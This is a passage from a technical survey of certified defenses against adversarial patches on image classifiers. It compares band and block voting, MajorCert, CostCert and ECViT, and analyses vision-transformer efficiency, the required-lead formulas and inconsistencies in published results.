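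The first step only saves time, since the other two steps would certify the same images. The gain comes because one patch has to attack all three classifiers from the same place. Suppose no patch can change the horizontal-band classifier's label, only a patch on the left can change the upright-band classifier's label, and only a patch on the right can change the block classifier's. Only the horizontal-band classifier is safe on its own, but wherever the patch is, at least two classifiers keep the right label, so the majority vote is still right.

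Combining the two band classifiers does not remove their weaknesses in this way. Whether a patch can change the upright-band result depends only on its horizontal position, and whether it can change the horizontal-band result depends only on its vertical position. If each classifier is vulnerable at some position, a patch placed where those positions cross can affect both. Apart from favorable ties, MajorCert can therefore certify an image only if at least one of the two classifiers is safe at every patch position.

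Zhou and colleagues tested MajorCert on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks. They compared it with PatchGuard in its best configuration and with the plain vote in the same configuration.

| Method | Clean, 2 × 2 test | Certified, 2 × 2 | Clean, 5 × 5 test | Certified, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, 2Δ rule | 86.6% | 69.6% | 84.2% | 57.1% |
| PatchGuard | 87.3% | 69.7% | 84.5% | 57.2% |
| MajorCert | 88.1% | 71.1% | 88.1% | 57.8% |

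Certified accuracy is 1.5 points higher than with the plain vote for the small patch and 0.7 points higher for the larger one. Zhou and colleagues describe the average gain as 11 times that of PatchGuard, but PatchGuard had gained only 0.1 points. Clean accuracy rises more, by nearly 4 points in the 5 × 5 test.

These gains require much more computation. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 upright bands, 32 horizontal bands and 1,024 blocks, so MajorCert runs its networks 1,088 times per image, compared with 32 times for upright bands alone. At ImageNet size, it would need 50,624 runs instead of 224. The analysis must also check 784 locations for a 5 × 5 patch, with up to 1,000 label combinations at each, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how long this analysis takes.

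MajorCert could in principle certify some images against both wide and tall patches. A 24 × 1 patch on CIFAR-10 touches 27 of the 32 vertical bands, but only 4 of the horizontal ones and 384 of the 1,024 blocks, so the predictions of two of the three classifiers could still stay the same. However, the experiments used only square patches, and the method remains untested with transformers or on ImageNet.

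### Keeping the right label among the top k

Some systems return a ranked list of labels. A shopping app, for example, may show its five best guesses for the product in a photograph. For such systems, a defender can try to prove that the true label stays among the top k whatever the patch contains. This guarantee is weaker than the usual one, where k = 1.

Zhou and colleagues show in their 2025 paper that applying the finer count to each rival separately overstates how many rivals an attacker could move ahead of the true label. In their example, 9 of 17 bands vote for "panda", 4 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". A patch that touches 3 of the panda bands leaves the panda with 6 votes. In separate comparisons, the dog and the cat could each rise to 4 + 3 = 7, putting the panda in third place in the worst case. But both comparisons use the same 3 votes, so the dog and the cat cannot both reach 7.

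Trying every way to divide the attacker's votes is not practical. With 50 votes and 999 wrong labels, there are about 10⁸⁶ ways. Their method, CostCert, instead computes the smallest number of votes that would push the true label out of the top k. Let $u_c(\ell)=n_c-a_c(\ell)$ be the votes for c that a patch at ℓ cannot touch, y the true label, and $u_{(i)}(\ell)$ the untouched votes of the i-th strongest rival. The cost is

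$$C_k(\ell)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\{0,\;u_y(\ell)-u_{(i)}(\ell)\},$$

and the image gets a certificate for the top k if $C_k(\ell)>\Delta$ at every location.

The true label can leave the top k only if at least k rivals tie or pass it. Each rival needs enough new votes to close its gap, so the attacker needs the fewest votes by choosing the k rivals with the smallest gaps. In the panda example, the dog and the cat each need 2 more votes to reach 6. The attacker would need 4 votes but has only 3, so the panda stays in the top two.

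For k = 1, the formula reduces to the finer count, so it certifies the same images. The advantage grows with k, as in the ImageNet results for 32-pixel patches. All three methods used ViT-Base and 19-pixel bands.

| | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy of the plain vote | 70.3% | 80.2% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Certified, separate comparisons | 41.0% | 47.2% | 49.8% | 52.1% |
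| Certified, PatchGuard | 43.5% | 52.5% | 57.1% | 62.2% |
| Certified, CostCert | 41.0% | 52.8% | 59.4% | 66.4% |

CostCert has the same clean accuracy as the plain vote, while PatchGuard's is 1.4 to 2.6 points lower. CostCert also did best for k from 2 to 5 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and on a German traffic sign dataset.

The difference is largest for big patches. A 96-pixel patch touches 114 of the 224 bands, just past the size at which a certificate for the top label becomes impossible. Even with a unanimous vote, the true label keeps only 110 votes and one rival could get 114. Separate comparisons allow every rival to get all 114 votes at once, so they certify nothing, even for long lists. But raising two rivals to 110 votes each would take 220 votes, and the patch can change only 114, so the true label is certain to stay in the top two. The bands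 voted unanimously for the right label on 2,365 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and CostCert certified all of them for k = 2. Across the three datasets, it certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images against 96-pixel patches for lists of five or ten.

Analyzing the votes for the whole ImageNet validation set took 1,048 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds per image, in addition to the time to run the transformer on the bands. Like most of the field, Zhou and colleagues tested only single square patches.

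The value of a top-k certificate depends on how the list is used. Zhou and colleagues motivate it partly with an app that identifies medicinal herbs, where an attack might put a toxic herb first. A top-five certificate doesn't prevent that. It guarantees only that the right herb is also on the list. This helps if a person checks all five entries, but is of little use if software acts on the first.

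## Why transformers read thin bands better, and how they are trained to

The proof works with any network, but the number of images it certifies depends on how often the base classifier recognizes an object from a strip covering about a twelfth of the photograph. To measure how much the choice of network matters, Salman and colleagues kept Levine and Feizi's 19-pixel bands and the 2Δ rule, took one vote per band throughout, and changed only the base classifier.

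### The same bands with a different network

Salman and colleagues paired three sizes of vision transformer with somewhat larger convolutional networks. They started all six from published weights for ordinary ImageNet classification, then trained each for 30 epochs, or passes through the training images, with one random 19-pixel band visible in each image.

| Base classifier | Parameters | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
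|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12M | 69.8% | 50.6% | 24.1% | 19.8% | 16.9% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5M | 72.0% | 52.3% | 27.3% | 22.9% | 19.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 26M | 76.1% | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% |
| ViT-Small | 22M | 79.7% | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126M | 78.9% | 61.4% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 24.1% |
| ViT-Base | 86M | 81.7% | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |

The transformer does better in every pair. Against 2% patches, it leads by 3 points in the smallest pair, 13 in the middle pair and 10 in the largest. ViT-Small also outperforms the Wide ResNet, which has almost six times as many parameters.

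The transformers were also better on full images, but only by 2 to 4 points. In the two larger pairs, most of the difference appears when the networks vote over bands instead. ResNet-50 loses about 25 points of clean accuracy with this change, while ViT-Small loses about 16. In the smallest pair, both networks lose about 19 or 20 points, so using a transformer doesn't by itself reduce the drop.

In the table, ResNet-50 certifies fewer images than ResNet-18, although it has twice the parameters and does better on whole photographs. This suggests that the set-up doesn't suit ResNet-50, in which case the 13-point gap overstates the transformer's advantage.

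Salman and colleagues also measured accuracy on single bands, where ViT-Small was up to 12 points better than ResNet-50. This accuracy equals the average share of votes that go to the right class, so 12 points correspond to about 27 extra votes out of 224. If those votes would otherwise have gone to the strongest rival, the lead grows by 54, which is more than half of the lead required against a 32-pixel patch. A moderate improvement on single bands can therefore allow many more images to be certified.

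On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller but more even. The networks take 224-pixel images, so Salman and colleagues enlarged the photographs sevenfold, which turns a 4-pixel band into a 28-pixel one, but they still measured patches in the original pixels. Against 4 × 4 patches, ViT-Tiny certified 58.5% of images, compared with 54.2% for ResNet-18. ViT-Small certified 63.8% and ResNet-50 59.0%, while ViT-Base certified 67.6% and the Wide ResNet 62.0%. Clean accuracy with ViT-Base was 90.8%.

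### What could explain the gap

Salman and colleagues attribute the result to the global reach of self-attention, which can connect the top and bottom of a band in a single layer. The network can also learn to give blank tokens little weight. A convolutional network mixes pixels near the band's edge with the blank area beside them long before it connects the band's top and bottom.

This account is plausible, but it was the intuition behind the design, and the swap does not test it because it changes more than the attention mechanism. The transformers started from DeiT weights and the ResNets from the standard weights in the TorchVision software library, so the two groups of networks had been trained differently on ImageNet before they were trained on bands.

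Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) tested the cause more directly in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*. They blacked out randomly chosen token squares in ImageNet photographs and tested ordinary pretrained networks on them. With half the image black, DeiT-small classified 70% correctly and ResNet50 0.1%. The larger DeiT-B was 37% accurate with nine tenths of the image black. Attention spread over the whole image in the early layers but concentrated on the visible squares in later ones, much as Salman and colleagues suppose.

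*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) includes attention maps in which a ViT-B ignored large objects covering its target, but ignored small ones less clearly. This is relevant to bands because a band leaves one or two very large blank areas. The maps are only examples, and the experiment did not involve certification.

Differences in training could still account for some of Naseer and colleagues' result, since transformers usually learn with heavy data augmentation (random distortions of the training images). In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed that difference by training ViT-Small and ResNet-50 with the same two augmentations, random cropping and mirroring. They then hid 16-pixel squares of the images. By the time a quarter of the image was hidden, the ResNet's predictions were largely unrelated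 to the photograph and had shifted to classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which look like a grid of black squares. The transformer mostly kept its original answer or moved to a related class.

Their main comparison has a different weakness, because they blacked out pixels for the ResNet but removed tokens for the transformer. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows the same contrast in a few example images, also with tokens removed. But Naseer and colleagues used black pixels for both networks and still found a very large gap. Together, the experiments make it likely that the architecture matters for networks never trained on partly hidden images.

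The base classifiers in a certified defense have trained on partly blank images, which should narrow the gap. When Jain and colleagues retrained their networks with half of the squares missing, the ResNet's predictions became much more stable, while the transformer behaved much as before. Confusion about blank areas is therefore a good explanation of why a ResNet fails without such training, but a weaker one of why ResNet-50 still trails after 30 epochs of training on bands.

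Dropping the blank tokens can't explain the advantage either. Salman and colleagues found that a band-trained transformer is about equally accurate whether it processes the blank tokens or drops them, although dropping them makes it several times faster.

In their most informative test of the cause, they trained and certified ResNet-50 and ViT-Small at band widths from 1 to 67 pixels. ResNet-50 did best at 37 pixels, where its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%. ViT-Small gained only 1.3 points over its result at 19 pixels. With each network at its best width, the transformer led by about 6 points instead of 13.

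So more than half of the gap in the middle pair came from a band width that Levine and Feizi chose before anyone used transformers for this, and that is too narrow for ResNet-50. The remaining 6 points may come from self-attention, the DeiT starting weights, or both. To separate these effects, one would have to start both architectures from weights trained with the same recipe and then tune the band width for each.

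### Wider bands on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

A defender can also widen the bands after training. Salman and colleagues used the ViT-Base trained on 19-pixel bands to vote on wider ones. The table gives accuracy against 32-pixel patches, the lead that the 2Δ rule requires, and the largest square patch that a unanimous vote could certify.

| Band width at test time | Lead must exceed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Largest certifiable square |
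|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 pixels | 100 votes | 69.3% | 38.3% | 93 pixels |
| 25 pixels | 112 votes | 71.1% | 38.8% | 87 pixels |
| 37 pixels | 136 votes | 73.2% | 38.2% | 75 pixels |

With 37-pixel bands, the winner needs a lead of more than 136 votes out of 224, or at least 181 votes if a single rival takes the rest. Yet certified accuracy hardly changes, because the wider bands produce enough extra correct votes to offset the stricter requirement. Clean accuracy rises by almost 4 points, to 3 points below an undefended ResNet-50 and more than 8 points below an undefended ViT-Base.

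ResNet-50 also improves, with clean accuracy rising from 51.5% to 57.8% and certified accuracy from 18.3% to 19.0%. But its certified accuracy reached 27% when it also trained on 37-pixel bands, so training on wide bands helped it more in the training experiment than voting on them did.

On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues confirmed Levine and Feizi's finding that certified accuracy peaks at a band width of 4 pixels and then drops steeply as the band widens. They report the contrast with ImageNet but don't explain it.

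The ranges they tested probably account for part of it. Levine and Feizi's widest band on CIFAR-10 was 11 pixels, a third of the 32-pixel image width. The same fraction of an ImageNet image would be 77 pixels, about twice the widest band in the table. At 81 pixels, with a 32-pixel patch, Δ reaches 112, half of all the votes, and no image can be certified. For 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, this happens at 12 pixels. The CIFAR-10 experiments therefore went almost to the limit, while the test-time experiment on ImageNet stopped at less than half of its limit.

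This can't be the whole explanation, since ViT-Small's certified accuracy stayed fairly stable in the training experiment, which went up to 67 pixels. The number of classes may also matter. A narrow strip is often enough to choose among ten classes, so widening it corrects few wrong votes, but widening it can correct many more when there are 1,000 classes.

Some images will be harder to classify at any of these widths. Salman and colleagues point out that clean accuracy may drop when the only distinguishing detail occupies a small region, because most bands miss it. If a bird differs from its relatives only in beak color, the vote could go to a more common-looking species.

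### Training a transformer to fill in what is hidden

Salman and colleagues trained their networks only to name the object in each band. In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) also trained their network to predict what lies next to the band. Their system is called ECViT, for Efficient Certifiable ViT.

The idea comes from language models such as BERT, which learn by guessing words removed from a sentence. Guessing the missing parts of a photograph is harder, because a strip of grass gives little information about what is beside it. Chen and colleagues therefore split the training into three stages, rather than having the network reconstruct a whole photograph from a thin band. They call this method progressive smoothed image modeling.

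1. A wide band covering about 60% of the image stays visible, and the network reconstructs the whole image.
2. A band covering 30% stays visible, and the network reconstructs a region of 60% centered on it.
3. Only the final b-pixel band stays visible, and the network reconstructs a region of 30% around it.

In the last stage, with b = 19 on a 224-pixel image, the model predicts a region 67 pixels wide from a visible band 19 pixels wide. The region always includes the band.

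For each token square in the region, the network predicts a target rather than the original pixels. Another network, already trained, has computed this target from the complete photograph. Chen and colleagues tried two sources for these targets. One was a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses images into compact codes and can rebuild the images from them. The other was an ordinary pretrained ViT, whose outputs the base classifier had to match, a training method called distillation.

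The training error adds up the two tasks. With VAE targets it is

$$L=\mathrm{CE}(l,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(Z_R,H_R),$$

where l stands for the network's class scores, y for the correct label, $H_R$ for its outputs at the token squares in the region R, and $Z_R$ for the targets there. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability. For distillation, the second term is the distance between the two sets of vectors:

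$$L=\mathrm{CE}(l,y)+\lambda\,\lVert Z_R-H_R\rVert_2.$$

The factor λ is 1,000, which Chen and colleagues chose to balance the gradients of the two terms.

Each stage lasts 30 epochs on ImageNet. Fine-tuning then runs for another 30 epochs, during which the network skips the blank tokens outside each band, which also makes ECViT fast. The reconstruction task is used only during training. The finished network votes on bands like any other base classifier, so the proof stays the same.

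To see what the stages contribute, Chen and colleagues left out the later stages and kept the total number of epochs constant. These are their results for ViT-Base with VAE targets and 32-pixel patches.

| Training | Clean, b = 19 | Certified, b = 19 | Clean, b = 37 | Certified, b = 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT-Base | 66.92% | 28.71% | 74.68% | 31.88% |
| Stage 1 | 72.60% | 38.00% | 77.95% | 38.78% |
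| Stages 1 and 2 | 73.30% | 39.69% | 78.40% | 40.73% |
| All three stages | 73.49% | 40.72% | 78.58% | 41.70% |

With 37-pixel bands, the full system reaches 78.58% clean accuracy, about 3 points below an undefended ViT-Base, and 41.70% certified accuracy. Defenses that hide only a small window of the image reach higher certified accuracy. When patches cover 10% of the image, ECViT certifies about 17% of ImageNet images and 39% of CIFAR-10 images.

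The second and third stages together add 2.7 to 2.9 points of certified accuracy, which supports narrowing the band gradually. The source of the targets matters less. At b = 37, distillation gave 40.84% certified accuracy, 0.9 points less than the VAE, and at b = 25 distillation was slightly ahead.

By far the largest gain, 9.3 points at b = 19, comes from replacing the plain ViT-Base with the single-stage version. That step both adds a reconstruction task and ignores blank tokens, which the plain version processes along with the rest of the image. Chen and colleagues report no version that ignores blank tokens without the reconstruction task, so we can't tell from their experiment how much reconstruction contributes to the gain. There is also reason to doubt the plain ViT-Base result.

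### Two baselines that disagree

Both papers appeared at the same conference in 2022, and both used a plain ViT-Base for derandomized smoothing with 19-pixel bands. Salman and colleagues certified 38.3% of ImageNet images against 32-pixel patches, and Chen and colleagues certified 28.71%. Their results also differ for the other networks that both groups tested, including close equivalents.

| Base classifier, b = 19 | Clean, Salman | Certified, Salman | Clean, Chen | Certified, Chen |
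|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 62.0% | 23.5% |
| ViT-Small | 63.5% | 31.6% | 63.9% | 27.8% |
| ViT-Base | 69.3% | 38.3% | 66.9% | 28.7% |
| Largest convolutional network | 61.4% | 28.1% | 69.4% | 35.0% |

(The largest convolutional network is the Wide ResNet for Salman and colleagues and ResNeXt-101, with 89 million parameters, for Chen and colleagues.)

How much ECViT's training appears to help depends on the baseline. At b = 19, ECViT certifies 12.0 points more than Chen and colleagues' plain ViT-Base, but only 2.4 points more than Salman and colleagues'. At b = 37, the gains over these two baselines are 9.8 and 3.5 points. The gain in clean accuracy at b = 37 varies less, at 3.9 points over Chen and colleagues' baseline and 5.4 over Salman and colleagues'.

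The certified gain disappears with the smaller transformer. The small ECViT certifies 28.85% at b = 19 and 29.74% at b = 37, while Salman and colleagues got 31.6% and 30.7% from a plain ViT-Small trained for a quarter as many epochs and without a reconstruction task.

Chen and colleagues' result for the plain ViT-Base is probably the outlier. Their ViT-Base certifies less than one point more than their ViT-Small, which has a quarter of the parameters, whereas the same increase in size added almost 7 points for Salman and colleagues. A third result also suggests this. Zhou, Wang and colleagues' ViT-Base certified 41.0% with the finer count, and it would probably have reached the high thirties under the 2Δ rule if the finer count helped it about as much as it helped BagCert.

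Several differences in training could have held the baseline back:

- **Length.** Chen and colleagues trained their plain models for 120 epochs and Salman and colleagues for 30. More training can hurt here. Salman and colleagues saw ResNets overfit badly to the bands unless they stopped early, and a large transformer might do the same. ECViT also trains for 120 epochs, but it spends half of them on wider bands.
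- **Starting weights.** Salman and colleagues name the DeiT weights. Chen and colleagues took theirs from the same software library but describe them only as a ViT pretrained on ImageNet.
- **Optimizer.** Salman and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.001. Chen and colleagues used AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight, with a step size of 0.00002.
- **Voting rule.** Chen and colleagues used Levine and Feizi's threshold vote with θ = 0.2. If the right class comes first in a band with a score of 0.15, the band votes for it under Salman and colleagues' rule and abstains under this one. A network that spreads its scores over many of the 1,000 classes would lose a lot of votes this way.

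Neither group changed these one at a time, so we can't tell which of them matters. Whatever the cause, it did not affect all networks alike, since Chen and colleagues got *better* results with ResNet-50 than Salman and colleagues did.

The CIFAR-10 results are similar, except that the weak baseline is the small transformer. Against 4 × 4 patches, the plain ViT-Small certifies 51.78% in Chen and colleagues' tests and 63.8% in Salman and colleagues'. ECViT's small version certifies 65.10%, which is 13 points more than the first baseline and 1.3 more than the second. The large version is better evidence for the training method. It certifies 76.38%, while the plain ViT-Base certifies 70.78% in Chen and colleagues' tests and 67.6% in Salman and colleagues'. A badly trained baseline is unlikely to explain a gain of at least 5.6 points over both.

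The disagreement also affects the comparison between architectures. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ResNeXt-101 beats the plain ViT-Base by 6.3 points at b = 19, whereas Salman and colleagues found the transformer ahead in their largest pair. The best plain transformer in either paper certifies 38.8%, and the best plain convolutional network 36.7%. This 2-point lead is much smaller than the 10 to 13 points in the original swap, and the two networks differ in training and voting rules. ECViT's 41.7% widens the lead to 5 points, but no one has given a convolutional network a comparable reconstruction task.

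## Dropping blank tokens and skipping bands

Running a ResNet-50 on every band takes more than 200 times as long as running it once on the whole image. Salman and colleagues reduced this time by leaving the blank parts of the image out of the transformer's computation, which makes each run faster, and by using only every fifth or tenth band, which means fewer runs.

### Leaving out the blank tokens

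Self-attention works on a set of tokens of any size, so a transformer can process a band as follows.

1. Cut the partly blanked image into token squares, turn each square into a token and add its position code.
2. Discard every token whose square is entirely blank.
3. Run the transformer's layers on the remaining tokens and the class token, and record the top class as one vote.

The network must add position codes before it drops the blank tokens. The remaining tokens no longer form a grid, so the codes are its only information about where in the image each token belongs.

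Step 2 uses the mask, which records the pixels the band keeps, and not the pixel values to determine which tokens to drop. A black square inside the band therefore stays, as does a square with only one visible column of pixels and zeros elsewhere. The mask depends only on where the band starts, so an attacker cannot influence which tokens the network drops, and the proof still holds.

Accuracy on single bands barely changed when Salman and colleagues dropped the blank tokens, on CIFAR-10 as well as ImageNet.

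### How much work this saves

In the 14 × 14 grid of token squares, a 19-pixel band that starts at the left edge of a token column covers that column and three pixels of the next. The band still touches only two columns if it starts up to 13 pixels further right, but it touches three if it starts 14 or 15 pixels over. So 196 of the 224 bands leave 28 of the 196 tokens, and the other 28 bands leave 42.

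The saving differs between the two main types of operation in a transformer. Self-attention compares every token with every other, so its cost grows with n²d for n tokens of d entries each. The fully connected layers, which include the two-layer network in each transformer layer, process tokens one at a time at a cost that grows with nd². An h × w image has hw/p² tokens, and a band b pixels wide has roughly hb/p², so the cost of one run falls from

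$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{hw}{p^2}\right)^{2}d+\frac{hw}{p^2}\,d^2\right)\quad\text{to}\quad O\!\left(\left(\frac{hb}{p^2}\right)^{2}d+\frac{hb}{p^2}\,d^2\right).$$

Compute falls by a factor of w²/b² for attention and w/b for the fully connected layers. For 19-pixel bands, these factors are 139 and 11.8.

The actual reduction in computation is smaller because the network has to keep a whole token even if the band covers only part of its square. For a 19-pixel band, the formula gives 16.6 tokens, but the actual number is 28 or 42. Keeping 28 tokens reduces computation by a factor of 49 in attention and 7 in the fully connected layers. With 42 tokens, the factors are about 22 and 4.7.

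The smaller factor matters more, because the fully connected layers account for most of the computation. For a full image in ViT-Base, the ratio of the attention term to the fully connected term is n/d, which is 196/768, or about a quarter. The constants hidden by the O-notation widen the gap. One layer needs about 2n²d multiplications for attention and 12nd² for the fully connected parts, so attention accounts for only about 4% of the total. The running time should therefore be roughly proportional to the number of tokens, and so to the band width. Salman and colleagues timed bands of different widths and found this roughly linear growth.

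### Measured running times

An undefended ViT-Base takes 0.95 seconds for 1,024 images, so 224 full runs would take 213 seconds. If each run processes only 2 of the 14 token columns, the estimate drops to 30.4 seconds. With the class token included, each run processes 29 of 197 tokens and the estimate is 31.3 seconds, close to the published 31.5 seconds. Salman and colleagues took their timings on an A100 graphics processor, averaged them over 50 trials, and excluded the time for loading images and moving them to the processor.

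The times for wider bands look odd at first.

| Seconds per 1,024 images | b = 19 | b = 25 | b = 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 6.81 | 6.82 | 12.64 |
| ViT-Small | 14.00 | 20.58 | 20.61 |
| ViT-Base | 31.51 | 31.52 | 58.74 |

A 25-pixel band touches three token columns from half of its starting positions, so a complete vote should take clearly longer than with 19-pixel bands. The reported time is the same for ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base, but almost half again as long for ViT-Small. This pattern would appear if each entry were the time for a single band position multiplied by 224. At widths of 19, 25 and 37 pixels, the timed bands would have touched two, two and four token columns for ViT-Base, and two, three and three for ViT-Small. If that is right, a complete vote with ViT-Base would take about 33, 39 and 49 seconds at the three widths, so the reported 19-pixel time would be nearly correct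 and the 37-pixel time too high.

Salman and colleagues also compared the transformers with ResNets, which processed each band as a full-size image. The table shows how many times faster each transformer was with 19-pixel bands.

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-101-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 5.85 | 21.96 | 101.99 |
| ViT-Small | 2.85 | 10.68 | 49.62 |
| ViT-Base | 1.26 | 4.75 | 22.04 |

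Between networks of roughly similar size, the transformer was 6 to 22 times faster. ViT-Base was faster even than ResNet-18, which has about a seventh as many parameters.

Part of this advantage exists even without dropping tokens. On full images, ViT-Base is 3.3 times as fast as the Wide ResNet, and dropping tokens multiplies that advantage by about 6.8. For ViT-Small and ResNet-50, the two factors are 1.7 and 6.4. A ResNet could also save work by reading a cropped band, since it averages over all positions before its last layer and accepts inputs of different widths. Salman and colleagues give no times or accuracies for that, but a transformer's speed advantage over such a ResNet would probably be smaller than the table shows.

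Dropping tokens makes training faster too, because each training image shows only one band.

### Voting with fewer bands

Many of the 224 votes are nearly redundant because neighboring bands overlap almost completely. With a stride of s, the defender uses only the bands that start at pixel columns 0, s, 2s and so on. This divides the number of runs by about s for any base classifier. The results for ViT-Base on ImageNet are as follows.

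| Band width | Stride | Seconds per 1,024 images | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 31.51 | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| 19 | 5 | 6.30 | 69.0% | 40.6% | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| 19 | 10 | 3.15 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| 37 | 1 | 58.74 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 37 | 5 | 11.75 | 73.1% | 41.9% | 36.4% | 33.5% |
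| 37 | 10 | 5.87 | 72.6% | 41.3% | 36.1% | 30.8% |

With 19-pixel bands, a stride of 10 makes the vote ten times faster. It lowers clean accuracy by one point, and certified accuracy by 1.4 points against 2% patches and by almost 7 points against 1% patches.

The strided times are exactly a fifth or a tenth of the full times, so Salman and colleagues probably calculated them rather than measured them. The error is small, since dividing by ten assumes 22.4 bands and the actual 23 take only about 3% longer.

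The defended ViT-Base takes 3.15 seconds. That is 4.7 times as long as an undefended ResNet-50, the comparison Salman and colleagues emphasize, and 3.3 times as long as an undefended ViT-Base. ViT-Small with the same stride would take 1.4 seconds, about twice as long as the ResNet-50 and 3.5 times as long as an undefended ViT-Small. PatchGuard, which they timed with a convolutional network that reads small regions, took 3.05 seconds and certified 26.0% of images against 2% patches, with 54.6% clean accuracy.

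### The required lead with a stride

With fewer bands, a patch also touches fewer of them. An m × m patch touches every band that starts within a certain run of m + b − 1 neighboring positions. If only every s-th position is in use, such a run contains at most

$$\Delta=\left\lceil\frac{m+b-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

starting positions, where the brackets mean rounding up. The winner still needs a lead of more than 2Δ votes. For a 32-pixel patch, 19-pixel bands and a stride of 10, this gives Δ = 50/10 = 5, so the winner needs a lead of at least 11 of the 23 votes.

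Salman and colleagues print a different formula, ⌈(m + s − 1)/s⌉, which doesn't include the band width b. At a stride of 1 it gives Δ = m, which contradicts their value of m + b − 1 for the full set of bands. The two strided formulas agree when b = s, meaning the bands lie side by side without overlapping.

The results show that the experiments used the correct count. The table below uses the same ViT-Base votes, with b = 19 and s = 10, for every patch size, so two patch sizes with the same Δ must have the same certified accuracy.

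| Patch side | Δ by counting | Δ from the printed formula | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 5 | 4 | 36.9% |
| 32 | 5 | 5 | 36.9% |
| 39 | 6 | 5 | 31.4% |

The certified accuracies are equal for the two smaller patches, as the count predicts, whereas the printed formula predicts equal accuracies for the two larger patches. The other five networks show the same pattern at this width and stride.

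Using the printed formula would produce false certificates. Suppose 16 of the 23 bands vote for "tabby cat" and 7 for "lynx". For a 23-pixel patch, the printed formula requires a lead of more than 8, so the cat prediction, with a lead of 9, would be certified. But the patch can touch five bands, and if all five switch from cat to lynx, the lynx wins 12 to 11.

### Why a longer stride sometimes certifies more

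Salman and colleagues found that certified accuracy moves up and down, rather than falling steadily, as the defender skips more bands. The rounding in Δ explains much of this variation.

For a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel bands, m + b − 1 is 50. With a stride of 8, 50/8 = 6.25 rounds up to 7, so the patch can touch 7 of 28 bands, or 25%. A stride of 10 divides 50 exactly, so the patch can touch 5 of 23 bands, or about 22%. The longer stride therefore requires a smaller lead as a share of the votes, but it leaves fewer votes.

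Rounding also explains why a stride of 10 hurts so much more against the smallest patch. For a 23-pixel patch, 41/10 = 4.1 rounds up to 5, which raises the required lead from 37% of the votes to 43%. For the 32-pixel patch, rounding has no effect, and the required lead hardly changes.

When rounding wastes part of a band, the defender can widen the bands without raising Δ. Against a 23-pixel patch with a stride of 10, the bands can be up to 28 pixels wide before Δ rises above 5. ViT-Base certifies 40.9% of images with 25-pixel bands, up from 36.9% with 19-pixel bands. Against a 32-pixel patch, the same widening raises Δ from 5 to 6, and certified accuracy falls from 36.9% to 35.2%. The best width therefore depends more on the patch size with a stride than with the full set of bands.

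### When the last band wraps around

The formula for Δ assumes that neighboring starting positions are at least s pixels apart. This assumption fails at the edge of the image if the bands wrap around and s does not divide 224. With a stride of 10, the last start is at 220, which is only 4 pixels before the image wraps around to the start at 0.

A 32-pixel patch at the left edge covers columns 0 to 31, so it touches the bands that start at 0, 10, 20 and 30. It also touches the bands that start at 210 and 220, which wrap around to cover columns 0 to 4 and 0 to 14, respectively. That makes six bands, one more than the formula allows. The same happens at 11 of the patch's 193 horizontal positions, all near the left edge.

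The short gap raises the maximum number of bands that a 32-pixel patch can intersect from five to six, but the maximum for a 23-pixel patch stays at five. Salman and colleagues report 36.9% certified accuracy for both sizes, which shows that they used the same Δ for both. The headline figure of 36.9% against 2% (32-pixel) patches is therefore valid only if their strided set avoids the short gap, for example because it ends at 210 or because the last bands do not wrap. If the set has all 23 bands and the last ones wrap, the 2Δ rule requires a lead of more than 12 votes instead of 10, and the certified accuracy would be 31.4%, the published figure for Δ = 6 in the same vote.

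With a stride of 5, the short gap raises the maximum from 10 to 11 bands for a 32-pixel patch, so the 37.7% result depends on the same condition. The results with a stride of 1 do not change.

A defender can avoid the problem by leaving out the band that starts at 220, or by choosing a stride that divides 224, such as 7 or 8. Counting the votes separately for each patch location also works, because it uses the number of bands a patch there actually touches. This would probably certify more images than using Δ = 6 everywhere, since a patch touches six bands at only a few locations.

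### Blocks instead of bands

The same two savings make it possible to test square blocks on ImageNet, where a full vote takes 50,176 runs. A 75-pixel block touches five or six token columns and five or six rows, which leaves 25 to 36 tokens. Salman and colleagues found that dropping the blank tokens made ViT-Small 4.85 times as fast. At that rate, the full vote would still take about 4,100 seconds for 1,024 images, compared with 14 seconds for bands.

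For blocks, the stride applies both across and down the image, so a stride of 10 leaves 23 × 23 = 529 blocks. By Salman and colleagues' own timings, ViT-Small then takes about 65 times as long as an undefended ResNet-50, not 2.8 times as they state. One run on 1,024 blanked images takes about 0.08 seconds, so 529 runs take about 44 seconds. The published factor matches 22.4 runs, which is 224 divided by 10 and counts the stride in only one direction.

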